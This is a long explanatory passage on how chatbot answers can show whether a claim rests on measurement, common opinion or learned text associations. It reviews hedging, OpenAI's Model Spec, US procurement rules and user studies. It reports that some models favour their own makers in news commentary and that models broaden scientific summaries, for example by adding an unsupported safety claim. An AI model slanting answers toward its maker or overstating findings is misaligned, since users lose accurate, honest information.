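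Messeri and Crockett also warn that science could "produce more but understand less" if researchers drift towards the questions AI handles well. Some later evidence fits this warning. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41 million natural science papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics studied shrank by about 5%. This comparison does not show that AI caused either difference, since ambitious scientists in crowded fields may also be the first to adopt new tools.

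Defenders of AI-assisted research reply that human methods also reflect particular standpoints, and that psychology spent decades generalising from students at Western universities. They add that even a poor simulation of rural pensioners may prompt a researcher to think about them, and that scientists routinely trust instruments and colleagues they cannot check in detail. These replies succeed where something independent can correct the model, such as a proof checker or an experiment. They are weaker when a model replaces human participants, because those participants could have shown that the simulation was wrong.

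### What to ask before citing a model

The useful question differs between the professions, because each has a different way of finding out that the model is wrong.

- **A judge** can ask, "Would a sample of ordinary readers, given this text and these facts, agree?" If the dispute is about what happened and not about what a word means, the judge needs evidence from the case instead.
- **A survey researcher** can ask, "On which similar questions have real people from this group answered, and did the model match the spread of their answers as well as the average?"
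- **A scientist** can ask, "What is the closest thing already in print, and what observation or proof supports the part that is new?"

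## Wording an answer so that its origin shows

A judge, pollster or scientist who consults a chatbot has to work out what the answer rests on, and its wording can make that easy or nearly impossible. An answer about people, places or causes should let a reader tell whether it rests on a measurement, on common opinion or only on patterns in text. Take three statements about secretaries:

- "Labour statistics show that most secretaries are women."
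- "Most people think of secretaries as women."
- "In the text I learned from, secretaries are usually women."

A hurried reader gets the same impression from all three statements, but they would stop being true at different times. If half of all secretaries were men next year, the first would be wrong as soon as statisticians counted them, the second once people noticed, and the third only after a developer trained a model on newer text.

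A reader also needs to know how firm the basis for an answer is. A national census and a head count in one office are both measurements, but the head count is very weak evidence about the country.

### Five answers to one question

In an invented example, a visitor asks a chatbot, "Why is the Norvale ferry always late?" Of the ferry's 1,000 scheduled sailings a year, 950 are on time, 40 are late and 10 are cancelled, but 80 of the 100 sentences about the ferry describe lateness.

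| Choice | Answer | What the visitor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | "I can't comment on ferry companies." | Nothing, so the false belief stays |
| List both sides | "Some passengers find it unreliable, others find it punctual." | That punctuality is a matter of taste |
| Attribute | "People often say that it runs late." | That many others share the belief |
| Give the statistic with its source | "The harbour log shows 40 late sailings out of 1,000 last year." | How often it is late, and where to check |
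| Correct the premise | "It isn't. It is usually on time." | That the belief is wrong, on the chatbot's word |

The last two work best together, because the statistic gives the visitor a reason to accept the correction. But both need a harbour log, and no such record exists for many questions about people.

Refusing avoids repeating a slur, and it is close to the right answer when someone asks which states are laziest. A reader who is told "Nobody has measured laziness by state, so I can't rank them" learns that the evidence is missing. A bare "I can't help with that" leaves them guessing whether the facts are missing, embarrassing or dangerous. Refusing is wrong where good figures exist. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for scores on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, by students' ethnicity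 and their parents' education (OpenAI, 2025). In the approved answer, the model looks up the averages and cites them. OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation.

**Listing both sides** suits questions of value. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 contested issues, such as abortion and gun control. They define a neutral answer as one that both camps approve of as much as possible and about equally. If three answers score 0.80 and 0.30, 0.65 and 0.62, and 0.40 and 0.40 with the two sides, the second is the neutral one. The third has perfectly equal scores, but both sides prefer the second.

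Answers with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs reached that point most often. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average, and people's approval of them was less than 10% below their approval of answers that took their own side. GPT-5.4 wrote all of these balanced answers, so other models may write them less well.

Stray and colleagues asked whether people favour carbon taxes and deliberately left out factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. Approval is a poor test of an answer that can be checked, because a ferry company and its angriest passengers might both be content with "opinions differ" even when the facts could settle their dispute.

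An answer such as "people often say that Mississippians are lazy" attributes the stereotype to people in general. This is also a claim about the world, and it needs a survey to support it, because a model learns from what people write, which can differ from what they think. Books mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, for example, although hardly anyone thinks that bananas are usually green. Even an accurate attribution can spread the stereotype, since some users will first learn it from the answer, and some will take the number of believers as evidence that it is true.

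An answer does less harm when it names a more specific source. For example, a model could write, "A newspaper index from around 2015 ranked southern states laziest, using figures such as television hours and the number of fast-food restaurants." Readers can then see where the ranking came from and how little those figures have to do with laziness.

**Giving a statistic** lets the reader check the answer, but a true figure can still mislead. "The Norvale ferry was late 40 times last year" sounds bad until the reader learns that the ferry had 1,000 scheduled sailings. A figure can also measure something other than what the user asked about, as when hours of television stand in for laziness. And a precise figure suggests that somebody counted. For a model unsure how many large animal species died out in the last ice age, OpenAI approves of the answer "over 100" and rejects "127".

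**Correcting the premise** addresses the user's mistake directly, if there is one. A model that answers "Why are most secretaries women?" with "That's a stereotype" rejects a true premise. False premises and unsupported ones also need different replies. The log contradicts the claim about the ferry, so "it isn't" is right. Nobody has tested the claim about Mississippi, so denying it would be as unfounded as making it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 18, 2026 update to the Model Spec clarifies how models should handle "false or unsupported premises".

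### When to hedge

The hedging in "Some research suggests that secretaries may tend to be women" is misleading because it makes a well-measured fact sound doubtful. "It might be Mississippi" on its own also misleads, because it implies that a right answer exists and that the model is close to it.

The Model Spec ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. When a model should hedge depends on how much better each outcome is than the next, which the ranking doesn't specify. Suppose the outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the model has a probability *p* of being right.

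- A flat statement earns 4*p* on average.
- A hedged one earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*.
- Silence earns 2.

All three score the same at *p* = 0.5. Above that the flat statement scores highest, and below it silence does, so hedging never scores higher than both. Now suppose that a confident wrong answer does real damage and scores −4. The flat statement then earns 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 4, and hedging is best when *p* is between 0.50 and 0.83. Hedges therefore belong where the model is more likely right than wrong and a mistake would do real damage. OpenAI likewise asks for more explicit uncertainty when the stakes are high.

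The ranking measures only whether an answer is right, so a model that guesses correctly from a stereotype scores the same as one that looked up the figure.

### What "X are Y" leaves out

"Mississippians are lazy" is a generic, a statement about a kind that doesn't specify how many of its members it covers. People accept generics that have many exceptions. They accept "ducks lay eggs" although drakes don't, and they can still accept "the Norvale ferry runs late" after checking the harbour log, because the ferry is late 40 times a year. Meeting a hard-working Mississippian doesn't refute "Mississippians are lazy", and it's unclear how many it would take. A finding has to be something that could have turned out differently, and a generic about people rarely includes a number that could be wrong.

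Generics also suggest that the link between group and trait is not accidental. In 2012 Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek tested this with a picture book about Zarpies, a people they invented so that nobody would already have opinions about them. Four-year-olds and adults given generic sentences, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", were more likely to treat the traits as inborn and fixed than those given sentences about one Zarpie at a time. Parents whom the researchers had led to think of Zarpies as a deeply distinct kind also used more generics when talking about them to their children.

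Noyes and Keil (2020) qualify this in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*. They used generics to describe either the biological or the cultural traits of another invented group to 240 American children aged four to nine. The children always took the traits to be more than accidental, but not always inborn. Four- and five-year-olds attributed them to upbringing. Older children saw some traits as part of the group's nature and others as learned, depending on whether the traits were biological or cultural.

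So "X are Y" invites readers to look for a cause inside the group, in its nature or its culture. In the Mississippi example that would be a mistake, because nobody has shown that there is anything to explain. In the secretaries example, the cause may lie in whom employers hired. These experiments used made-up groups and mostly tested children, so they don't show how strongly one sentence from a chatbot influences an adult who already has views about the South.

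A generic statement such as "Bananas are yellow when ripe" doesn't need a percentage. Generic statements become a problem when members of the group differ a lot on the trait.

### Summaries that go further than the study

A model can also turn a researcher's careful finding into a generic statement. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping the quantity or the specific group, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation.

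One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide, at 0.75 or 1.5 milligrams, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. The output of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the dose, the 26-week period and the placebo comparison, and added the claim that the drug was safe.

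The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of the models' summaries of them, contained at least one broad conclusion of these kinds. For the last column, the researchers also told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
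| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models more likely to draw broad conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether mentioning inaccuracy causes it, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. Setting the randomness of word choice to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

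For 100 full medical articles, the researchers also had summaries that experts wrote for NEJM Journal Watch, a medical newsletter. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than the articles' own. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. But these experts write for doctors, and a university press office might do no better than the models.

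Models rarely made the opposite mistake. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 100 medical abstracts and narrowed three.

The study describes Llama 3.3's summaries as about 39 times more likely than the abstracts to generalise, but 39 is a ratio of odds. The summaries generalised 89% of the time and the abstracts 20%, which is a difference of about four and a half times. The count also includes slight changes along with serious ones. One abstract reported that drinking coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. That widens the claim from the people in the trial to everyone, yet many doctors would write the same. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether the original had made the wider claims, not whether those claims were justified.

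The tests ran between January 2024 and March 2025. Models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek from late in that period mostly did worse than those from the start, while Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts at either time. This trend is a reason to test today's models, but it doesn't show how they perform. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Peters and Chin-Yee's simplest proposed remedy is for developers to instruct models to report results in the past tense. "Patients who took the drug had lower blood sugar" keeps the reader's attention on the patients in the trial.

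### What developers and the US government ask for

Developers' published rules are relevant to these choices. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior". Under the October 2025 version of the spec, a model should answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources". On contested topics, it should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". It should avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists.

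One of the examples applies to forced choices like those that produced "Mississippi". A user demands that the model pick a side in a debate, and the approved reply is that it is "flipping an imaginary coin and landing on: YES". The reader gets an answer and learns that it is arbitrary. The Oxford researchers had told ChatGPT to reply with only the name of a state, which left no room to say that the choice was arbitrary.

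*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes the passage on political and social topics from the constitution Anthropic publishes for its model Claude. In that passage, Anthropic says it wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as "fair and trustworthy" and wants Claude to be "unbiased and even-handed in its approach".

The US government sets rules as a customer. President Trump signed an executive order on July 23, 2025, which appears as the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It covers language models that federal agencies buy. The White House budget office, OMB, told agencies how to apply it in a memo that December, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). There are two principles:

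- **Truth-seeking.** Models must be truthful, put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".
- **Ideological neutrality.** Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

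Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to write the principles into their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) has since told its staff that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models. An agency must ask the seller for its rules on acceptable use, a document describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. It *may* also ask for results of bias tests, and for features that make a model cite its sources or show where an output came from. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

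### Whether the rules separate frequent claims from verified ones

A model that has learned about the Norvale ferry only from newspapers could follow all of these rules and still answer "It is usually late".

The truth-seeking principle would probably not stop this error. The newspapers are reliable, since every late sailing they reported took place, and they don't contradict one another. They are incomplete, but a reader can't learn from them that 950 of the 1,000 scheduled sailings were on time. The neutrality principle doesn't apply either, because nobody encoded the error intentionally, and the same is true of a stereotype about Mississippi that came from the corpus. Anthropic's passage concerns fairness between political camps, and people on the left and right can share a false belief about a ferry.

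OpenAI's rules come closer, because a model that looked for evidence would find the harbour log, and the SAT example shows what a verified answer looks like. But "level of acceptance and evidential support" combines two measures in one scale. They conflict for the ferry, since most people accept that it is late and the log shows that it isn't, and the rule doesn't specify which should take priority. The Model Spec also lists causes of uncertainty, including outdated information, gaps in knowledge and questions that nobody can answer. It omits claims that the model has encountered thousands of times but nobody has checked, and a model is likely to be confident about them.

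The order was aimed at developers who build their politics into a model, and a short memo on purchasing can't settle how to handle evidence. OMB could still close much of the gap by making citations a standard request rather than an optional one. A developer could do the same by adding a rule that when a model makes a claim about a group and can't name anyone who measured it, the answer should include that fact.

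The Model Spec also lets a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models instruct the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. In the approved example, the model then presents that view as its own, which hides the answer's origin, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Under the US principle, by contrast, developers may build in a partisan judgment only if the user asked for it or can readily see it.

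Written rules also don't guarantee how a model will behave. Finke and Casper gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, with 25 different requests for comment. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own maker's troubles more favourably than those of other companies. Finke and Casper found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. The largest gap, xAI's, was 0.15 on a scale where 1 means entirely favourable to the maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. A reader would be unlikely to notice it from a single answer.

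### What a model can know about its sources

Models would struggle to follow a rule that tells them to name their sources, because training keeps no record of which passage changed which of a model's internal numbers. People often remember a fact but forget which book it came from, and a model is in that position with nearly everything it learned in training. If a user asks, "Where did you learn that?", the model predicts a likely reply, as it does with any other text. It may name a real book that contains the fact, or a plausible one that doesn't.

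A model can still make a reasonable guess about where its answer comes from. The Model Spec gives the example of hashes, strings of letters and digits that a fixed calculation produces from a word. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may give it from memory and mention that it is widespread there. The hash of "gremlin" isn't widespread, so the model should recommend a tool that calculates it. Frequency in text is a good sign for hashes because every copy goes back to the same calculation. It isn't a good sign for sentences about lazy Mississippians, which are also copied but don't go back to a measurement.

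Unlike learned associations, search results are in the model's input when it writes the answer, and the program running the model can record which pages it opened. A reader can then check those pages, but they may still be poor sources, as one of OpenAI's own examples shows.

In an OpenAI example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. OpenAI rejects an answer from memory, 6,109,644 according to the 2022 census, as likely out of date. It approves an answer from a web search, "approximately 6,972,807" in January 2025, which the website Worldometer calculated from United Nations data. The second figure is 14% higher. Paraguay could not have grown nearly that much in about two years, so most of the gap must come from the method. The remembered figure is a count, while the newer one is an estimate, even though it is given to the exact person. A better answer would give both: "The 2022 census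 counted about 6.1 million people. Estimates based on UN data are closer to 7 million."

A web search can also return a learned association that now appears to have a reputable source. News sites have published ChatGPT's rankings of places, so a chatbot that searches for the laziest US state may find an article about the state an earlier chatbot picked when it was forced to choose. The chatbot could cite that article accurately and still hide that the claim came from another chatbot.

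For models whose training text is public, a third kind of tool searches the corpus itself. The Allen Institute for AI offers one for its open OLMo models, called OLMoTrace, which finds long word-for-word matches between an answer and the training documents. A match proves that the words were in the corpus, but not that the matching document caused the answer or is correct. An answer worded differently from its sources may have no match. Matches are still useful evidence of where a claim may have come from, for example when a claim about a town matches twenty lists of jokes and no statistics.

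A model's statements about what it did in the conversation, such as running a search or a calculation, can be exact, but its statements about what it learned before are only guesses. The most dependable labels come from the application, which can mark each sentence as "from this page", "calculated" or "from memory" without relying on the model's description of itself.

### One answer, rewritten

If a user asks, "Are kids bad at tests if their parents dropped out of school?", a bare generic answer would be "Children of uneducated parents are bad at tests". This gives no quantity, source or limit, and it invites the reader to look for something wrong with the children.

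In the Model Spec's SAT example, high school seniors in 2024 averaged 903 if their parents had no high school diploma and 961 if their parents had only a high school diploma. The gap is 58 points on a scale from 400 to 1,600.

An answer that reports an average gap should also show how much the groups overlap, because readers tend to picture two separate groups. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points, a round figure chosen for illustration, the difference between one random student from each group has a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283 points. The 58-point average gap is about a fifth of that, so the student from the lower-scoring group would score higher in about 42% of such pairs.

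The rewritten answer could read:

> On average they score somewhat lower, but the groups overlap a great deal. Among US high school seniors in 2024, students whose parents had no high school diploma averaged 903 on the SAT, and those whose parents had only a high school diploma averaged 961. The figures come from the College Board's annual report, which I just looked up. They cover only students who took the SAT and don't show what causes the gap.

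The last sentence is more careful than OpenAI's approved answer, which adds that a "complex interplay of underlying factors" influences the scores, including access to quality education. That is probably true, but it is a causal claim that follows the citation and has no source of its own. A user who wants to know why the gap exists should get an answer with its own evidence.

A casual question doesn't need a paragraph in reply, since most of the content fits in one line: "On average, yes: 903 against 961 on the SAT in 2024, among students who took it (College Board)." If the model has no search tool, an honest answer is vaguer: "I recall a gap of roughly 50 or 60 points on the SAT, but I haven't checked it, and the College Board publishes the figures." If the user had asked whether such children are lazy, the answer should be that nobody has measured it.

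## Testing what readers took away

The rewritten answer about SAT scores looks clearer than the unqualified generalization, but whoever rewrote it already knows where the figures came from, so they can't easily judge how well it works. A wording works if readers understand what the claim is based on and how much to trust it. Researchers have tested disclaimers, labels, hedges and links on several thousand people. Some had almost no effect, and some made people more confident in wrong answers.

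### A disclaimer on a true answer

In January 2026 ChatGPT displayed the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a similar but more pointed warning in *AI talking science*, in the Journal of Science Communication. In October 2023 they asked 508 German adults to imagine a friend who wanted advice on sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Everyone read the same conversation between a user and a fictional chatbot about the particles and their possible health risks. Half of them first read a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality.

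The warning had little effect. It lowered ratings of the chatbot's trustworthiness by about 0.14 standard deviations and ratings of the information's credibility by about 0.12, and chance could explain both. Ratings of objectivity fell by about 0.2, which was statistically significant but smaller than the 0.3 the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful effect. People's existing attitudes to chatbots made far more difference. Of all participants, 55% failed a check on whether they had been told about the chatbot's data sources, but excluding them did not change the result.

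The conversation in Greussing and colleagues' experiment was factually correct, so a warning that made people doubt it would have done harm. Because the experiment had no false version, it can't show whether such a warning helps readers tell good answers from bad ones.

Their second experiment, with 1,059 people, attributed the same text to either a chatbot or a human scientist. Participants trusted the scientist more (5.64 versus 5.11 on a seven-point scale) and thought the scientist more objective, the reverse of what the machine heuristic predicts. Those who saw the text appear gradually, with typing indicators, thought it more objective than those who saw it all at once, whichever source was named. Because the way text appears can affect readers' judgments without being evidence for its claims, a test of wording should display the answer exactly as the product does.

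### Labels that name the author

Laws and proposals in the European Union and the United States call for labels on AI-generated content. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues that tested the effects of such labels. In 2024, 1,601 US residents read a short argument about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. An AI had written all the arguments, and the researchers had corrected the errors. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and named no author for the rest.

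The arguments moved support for the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average. The label did not significantly affect that shift, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it, although 92% believed the label.

Readers were not necessarily careless, because an argument for paying athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. The label also didn't show what the claims were based on. It described the model favorably, as an "expert" trained in US policy, and the researchers chose fairly uncontroversial topics. A plain "AI-generated" label on a doubtful claim might have more effect.

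### Hedges

Small differences in hedging can change how people use an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
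| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Readers relied less on "Pretty sure" than on a phrase that expressed no confidence. However, every percentage in the table is a multiple of four, which would fit about 25 judgments per phrase. If so, the difference between 52% and 68% is four judgments, which chance could easily produce. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for chance to explain.

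Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether hedges help people give better answers. In September 2023, 404 American crowd workers answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, and the other three had help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on four of the questions. Of those three groups, one saw no hedges, one saw first-person hedges on half of the answers, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and one saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether the answer was wrong.

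People who saw AI answers with first-person hedges got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for those who saw AI answers without hedges. Those who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9% right, but that smaller improvement could be due to chance. The group without AI did best, at 74.2%, largely because the AI was wrong half the time. The next table splits the results by whether the AI was right.

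| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

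In the first-person group, hedging raised readers' scores by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered them by 3.0 when it was right. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the net effect is 8.4 × (1 − *a*) − 3.0 × *a*, which is zero when *a* is about 0.74. For impersonal hedges, the gain of 15.2 and loss of 11.7 balance when *a* is about 0.57. If these estimates held for a system that was right nine times in ten, hedging at random would lower users' scores by about two points with first-person hedges and nine with impersonal ones. The split by right and wrong answers was exploratory, so the exact thresholds are uncertain, but hedges clearly need to go on answers that are more likely to be wrong.

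First-person hedges may also have affected how people treated answers without hedges. People who saw them caught 43.6% of the AI's unhedged mistakes, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. They were also less willing to use the system again, rating their willingness at 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25.

Kim and colleagues asked participants why they thought the AI hedged. In the impersonal group, 51.5% blamed conflicting information or a hard question, compared with 41.3% in the first-person group. Only 7.4% of the impersonal group attributed the hedging to the AI's limits, compared with 20.7% of the first-person group. So "it's not clear" led more readers to think the evidence was unclear. They would be mistaken if the evidence were clear and the uncertainty came only from the model's limits.

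In a study that UC Irvine (2025) summarises, people were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Naming a source usually makes an answer longer, so a test that compares answers with and without a source should also keep them to a similar length.

### When the model states its confidence

A model could also give its confidence as a number. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* with 1,364 people, and analysed 1,161 of them. Each person answered ten yes-or-no reasoning questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Then one group could revise with no new information, a second saw the answer of GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and a third saw the answer and the model's own estimate of the chance that it was right.

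| Second stage | Correct, before and after | Average confidence, before and after | Overconfidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8%, 65.2% | 68.1%, 69.2% | 3.3, 4.0 points |
| Model's answer | 63.0%, 69.0% | 66.7%, 77.7% | 3.7, 8.7 points |
| Answer and stated confidence | 62.4%, 69.9% | 68.5%, 84.5% | 6.1, 14.6 points |

Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of correct answers. Seeing the model's answer made people more accurate, but their confidence rose more than their accuracy, so overconfidence increased. Also seeing the model's stated confidence made people much more confident but not significantly more accurate. The three models' stated confidence misled people because it averaged about 92% on this set of questions, while the models were right about 70% of the time.

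Someone who copied the model's answer every time would also have been right about 70% of the time, roughly the same as both groups. When the model's stated confidence was below 90%, seeing its answer did not make people more accurate, but they still became more confident. These readers seem to have taken a stated confidence of 85% as encouragement, though the developer may see it as a caution.

### Links and explanations

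Kim returned to the subject with other colleagues in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which tested the effect of links. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight hard factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional model that was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer came with an explanation and whether it came with three links to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate.

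| Theta's answer came with | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Links helped in both cases, but even with links and no explanation, people rejected fewer than a third of the wrong answers. Compared with links plus an explanation, people given links alone did 8.7 points better when Theta was wrong and 6.5 points worse when it was right. On these figures, adding the explanation is worthwhile if a model is right more than about 57% of the time.

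Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got 37.0% of the questions right and people who ignored the links got 24.2%, although part of that gap may exist because more careful people click. Links also raised people's confidence in wrong answers that had no explanation, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. This fits the interviews in which chatbot users took links as proof.

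People answered correctly more often when a wrong explanation contradicted itself. In three of the twelve wrong explanations, the facts given contradicted the answer. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People got 30.3% of these questions right, compared with 16.7% when the wrong explanation was consistent. But the contradictions were accidental and occurred in only three questions, which may simply have been easier.

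In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) showed some of their 604 participants a video of under five minutes that explained next-word prediction. Those who watched it relied on Theta's answers about as much as everyone else did, except that they relied less on inconsistent answers. This limits what a lesson on how models work can do, because an answer based on a learned association need not be inconsistent.

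In a smaller study before the Theta experiment, 16 people thought aloud while they used ChatGPT. Nine took its replies as explanations of how it had reached the answer, at least when the replies included sources or step-by-step working. Readers who see a link can therefore conclude that the claim came from that page, although the model may have added the link afterwards.

### How many people click

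Survey figures suggest that few people follow links outside the laboratory too. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its yearly report (2026). In 27 markets, 4% said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) also reports that 20% of people trust news from chatbots. This widely quoted figure is easy to misread because it combines people who use chatbots, 44% of whom trust news from them, with people who don't, 17% of whom do.

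The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reported the 4% under the heading "Almost nobody clicks through to original sources". But the 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, and only 9% of the people in those markets used chatbots for news. Among those who did, the share is 42%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The 44% who trust chatbot news and the 4% who click are therefore shares of different groups.

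The 42% is also self-reported. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, participants said in 64% to 72% of cases that they had based an answer on their own reading of the linked sources, but they had opened a link in only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the titles as reading the sources. A developer who wants to know whether readers use links should record clicks rather than ask about them.

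### A procedure for testing a wording

The experiments above mostly measured trust or correct answers. Few tested what readers thought a claim was based on, which is needed to tell whether they mistake learned associations for findings. Such a test needs at least one well-founded claim, such as "Most secretaries in the United States are women," and one unfounded claim, such as "Working women are younger than working men." The second is a common association in images and text, but official figures don't support it.

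1. Write two versions of each answer that differ only in how they show the claim's origin. Version A might be "Most secretaries are women", and version B "Labour statistics show that most secretaries are women".
2. Before showing anything, ask readers how likely each claim is to be true, from 0 to 100.
3. Assign each reader at random to version A or version B, and show it in the real interface.
4. Ask for the same estimate again.
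5. Ask, "What does this claim rest on?" Let readers answer in their own words first, because a list of options gives hints. Then offer options such as "somebody measured it", "many people believe it", "the chatbot picked it up from text" and "I can't tell".
6. Tell readers at the end which claims were false, so that the test doesn't spread them.

Asking readers for an estimate before they see the answer shows how far it moved each of them. Similarly, in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer each question alone before seeing a model's advice. However, people may defend their first estimate. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, people who started out fairly confident barely moved, so claims that readers are unsure about give a more sensitive test. Comparing the two versions also matters, because even the group that saw nothing new in that experiment became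 about one point more confident on the second try.

Readers should score higher when they can tell the claims apart. In these invented results, each number is readers' average estimate of how likely a claim is to be true.

| | Before | Plain answer | Warning on every answer | Origin stated for each claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries (well founded) | 70 | 85 | 75 | 85 |
| Age of working women (false) | 50 | 65 | 55 | 45 |
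| Gap | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The general warning lowered belief in both the false claim and the true claim by ten points compared with the plain answer, so readers told them apart no better than before. This is blanket distrust and should count as a failure, but a test of only the false claim would have made the warning look effective. Stating the origin of each claim doubled the gap between belief in the true and false claims.

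### How many readers it takes

Suppose 40% of readers of version A name the origin correctly, and the team wants to detect a rise to 50% with version B. The number of readers needed for each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂. For shares of 40% and 50%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 = 384.2, so each version needs 385 readers. The number needed depends heavily on the size of the rise.

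| Rise to detect | Readers per version |
|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 95 |
| 40% to 50% | 385 |
| 40% to 45% | 1,529 |

Some readers will fail attention checks. Kim and colleagues discarded 38% of the responses to their medical experiment, while the Theta experiment lost 4%. To get 770 usable readers, a team would have to recruit about 1,250 people at the first rate and 800 at the second.

Guessing makes a rise in knowledge look smaller than it is. If readers who don't know the origin pick one of four options at random, 40% correct means that about 20% knew the answer, since 20% + 80% × 0.25 = 40%, and 50% correct means that about 33% knew. A ten-point rise in correct answers would then mean a rise of about 13 points in the share of readers who knew.

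Showing that the new wording does not reduce belief in the true claim can take more readers than showing that it helps. If 80% of readers believe the true claim in both versions, 385 readers per version give a margin of error of about 5.7 points on the difference, so the test could find "no significant difference" even if belief had fallen by five points. To have the same 80% chance of ruling out a fall that large, the test needs about 1,000 readers per version. A team that can't recruit that many should report how large a fall its test could have missed.

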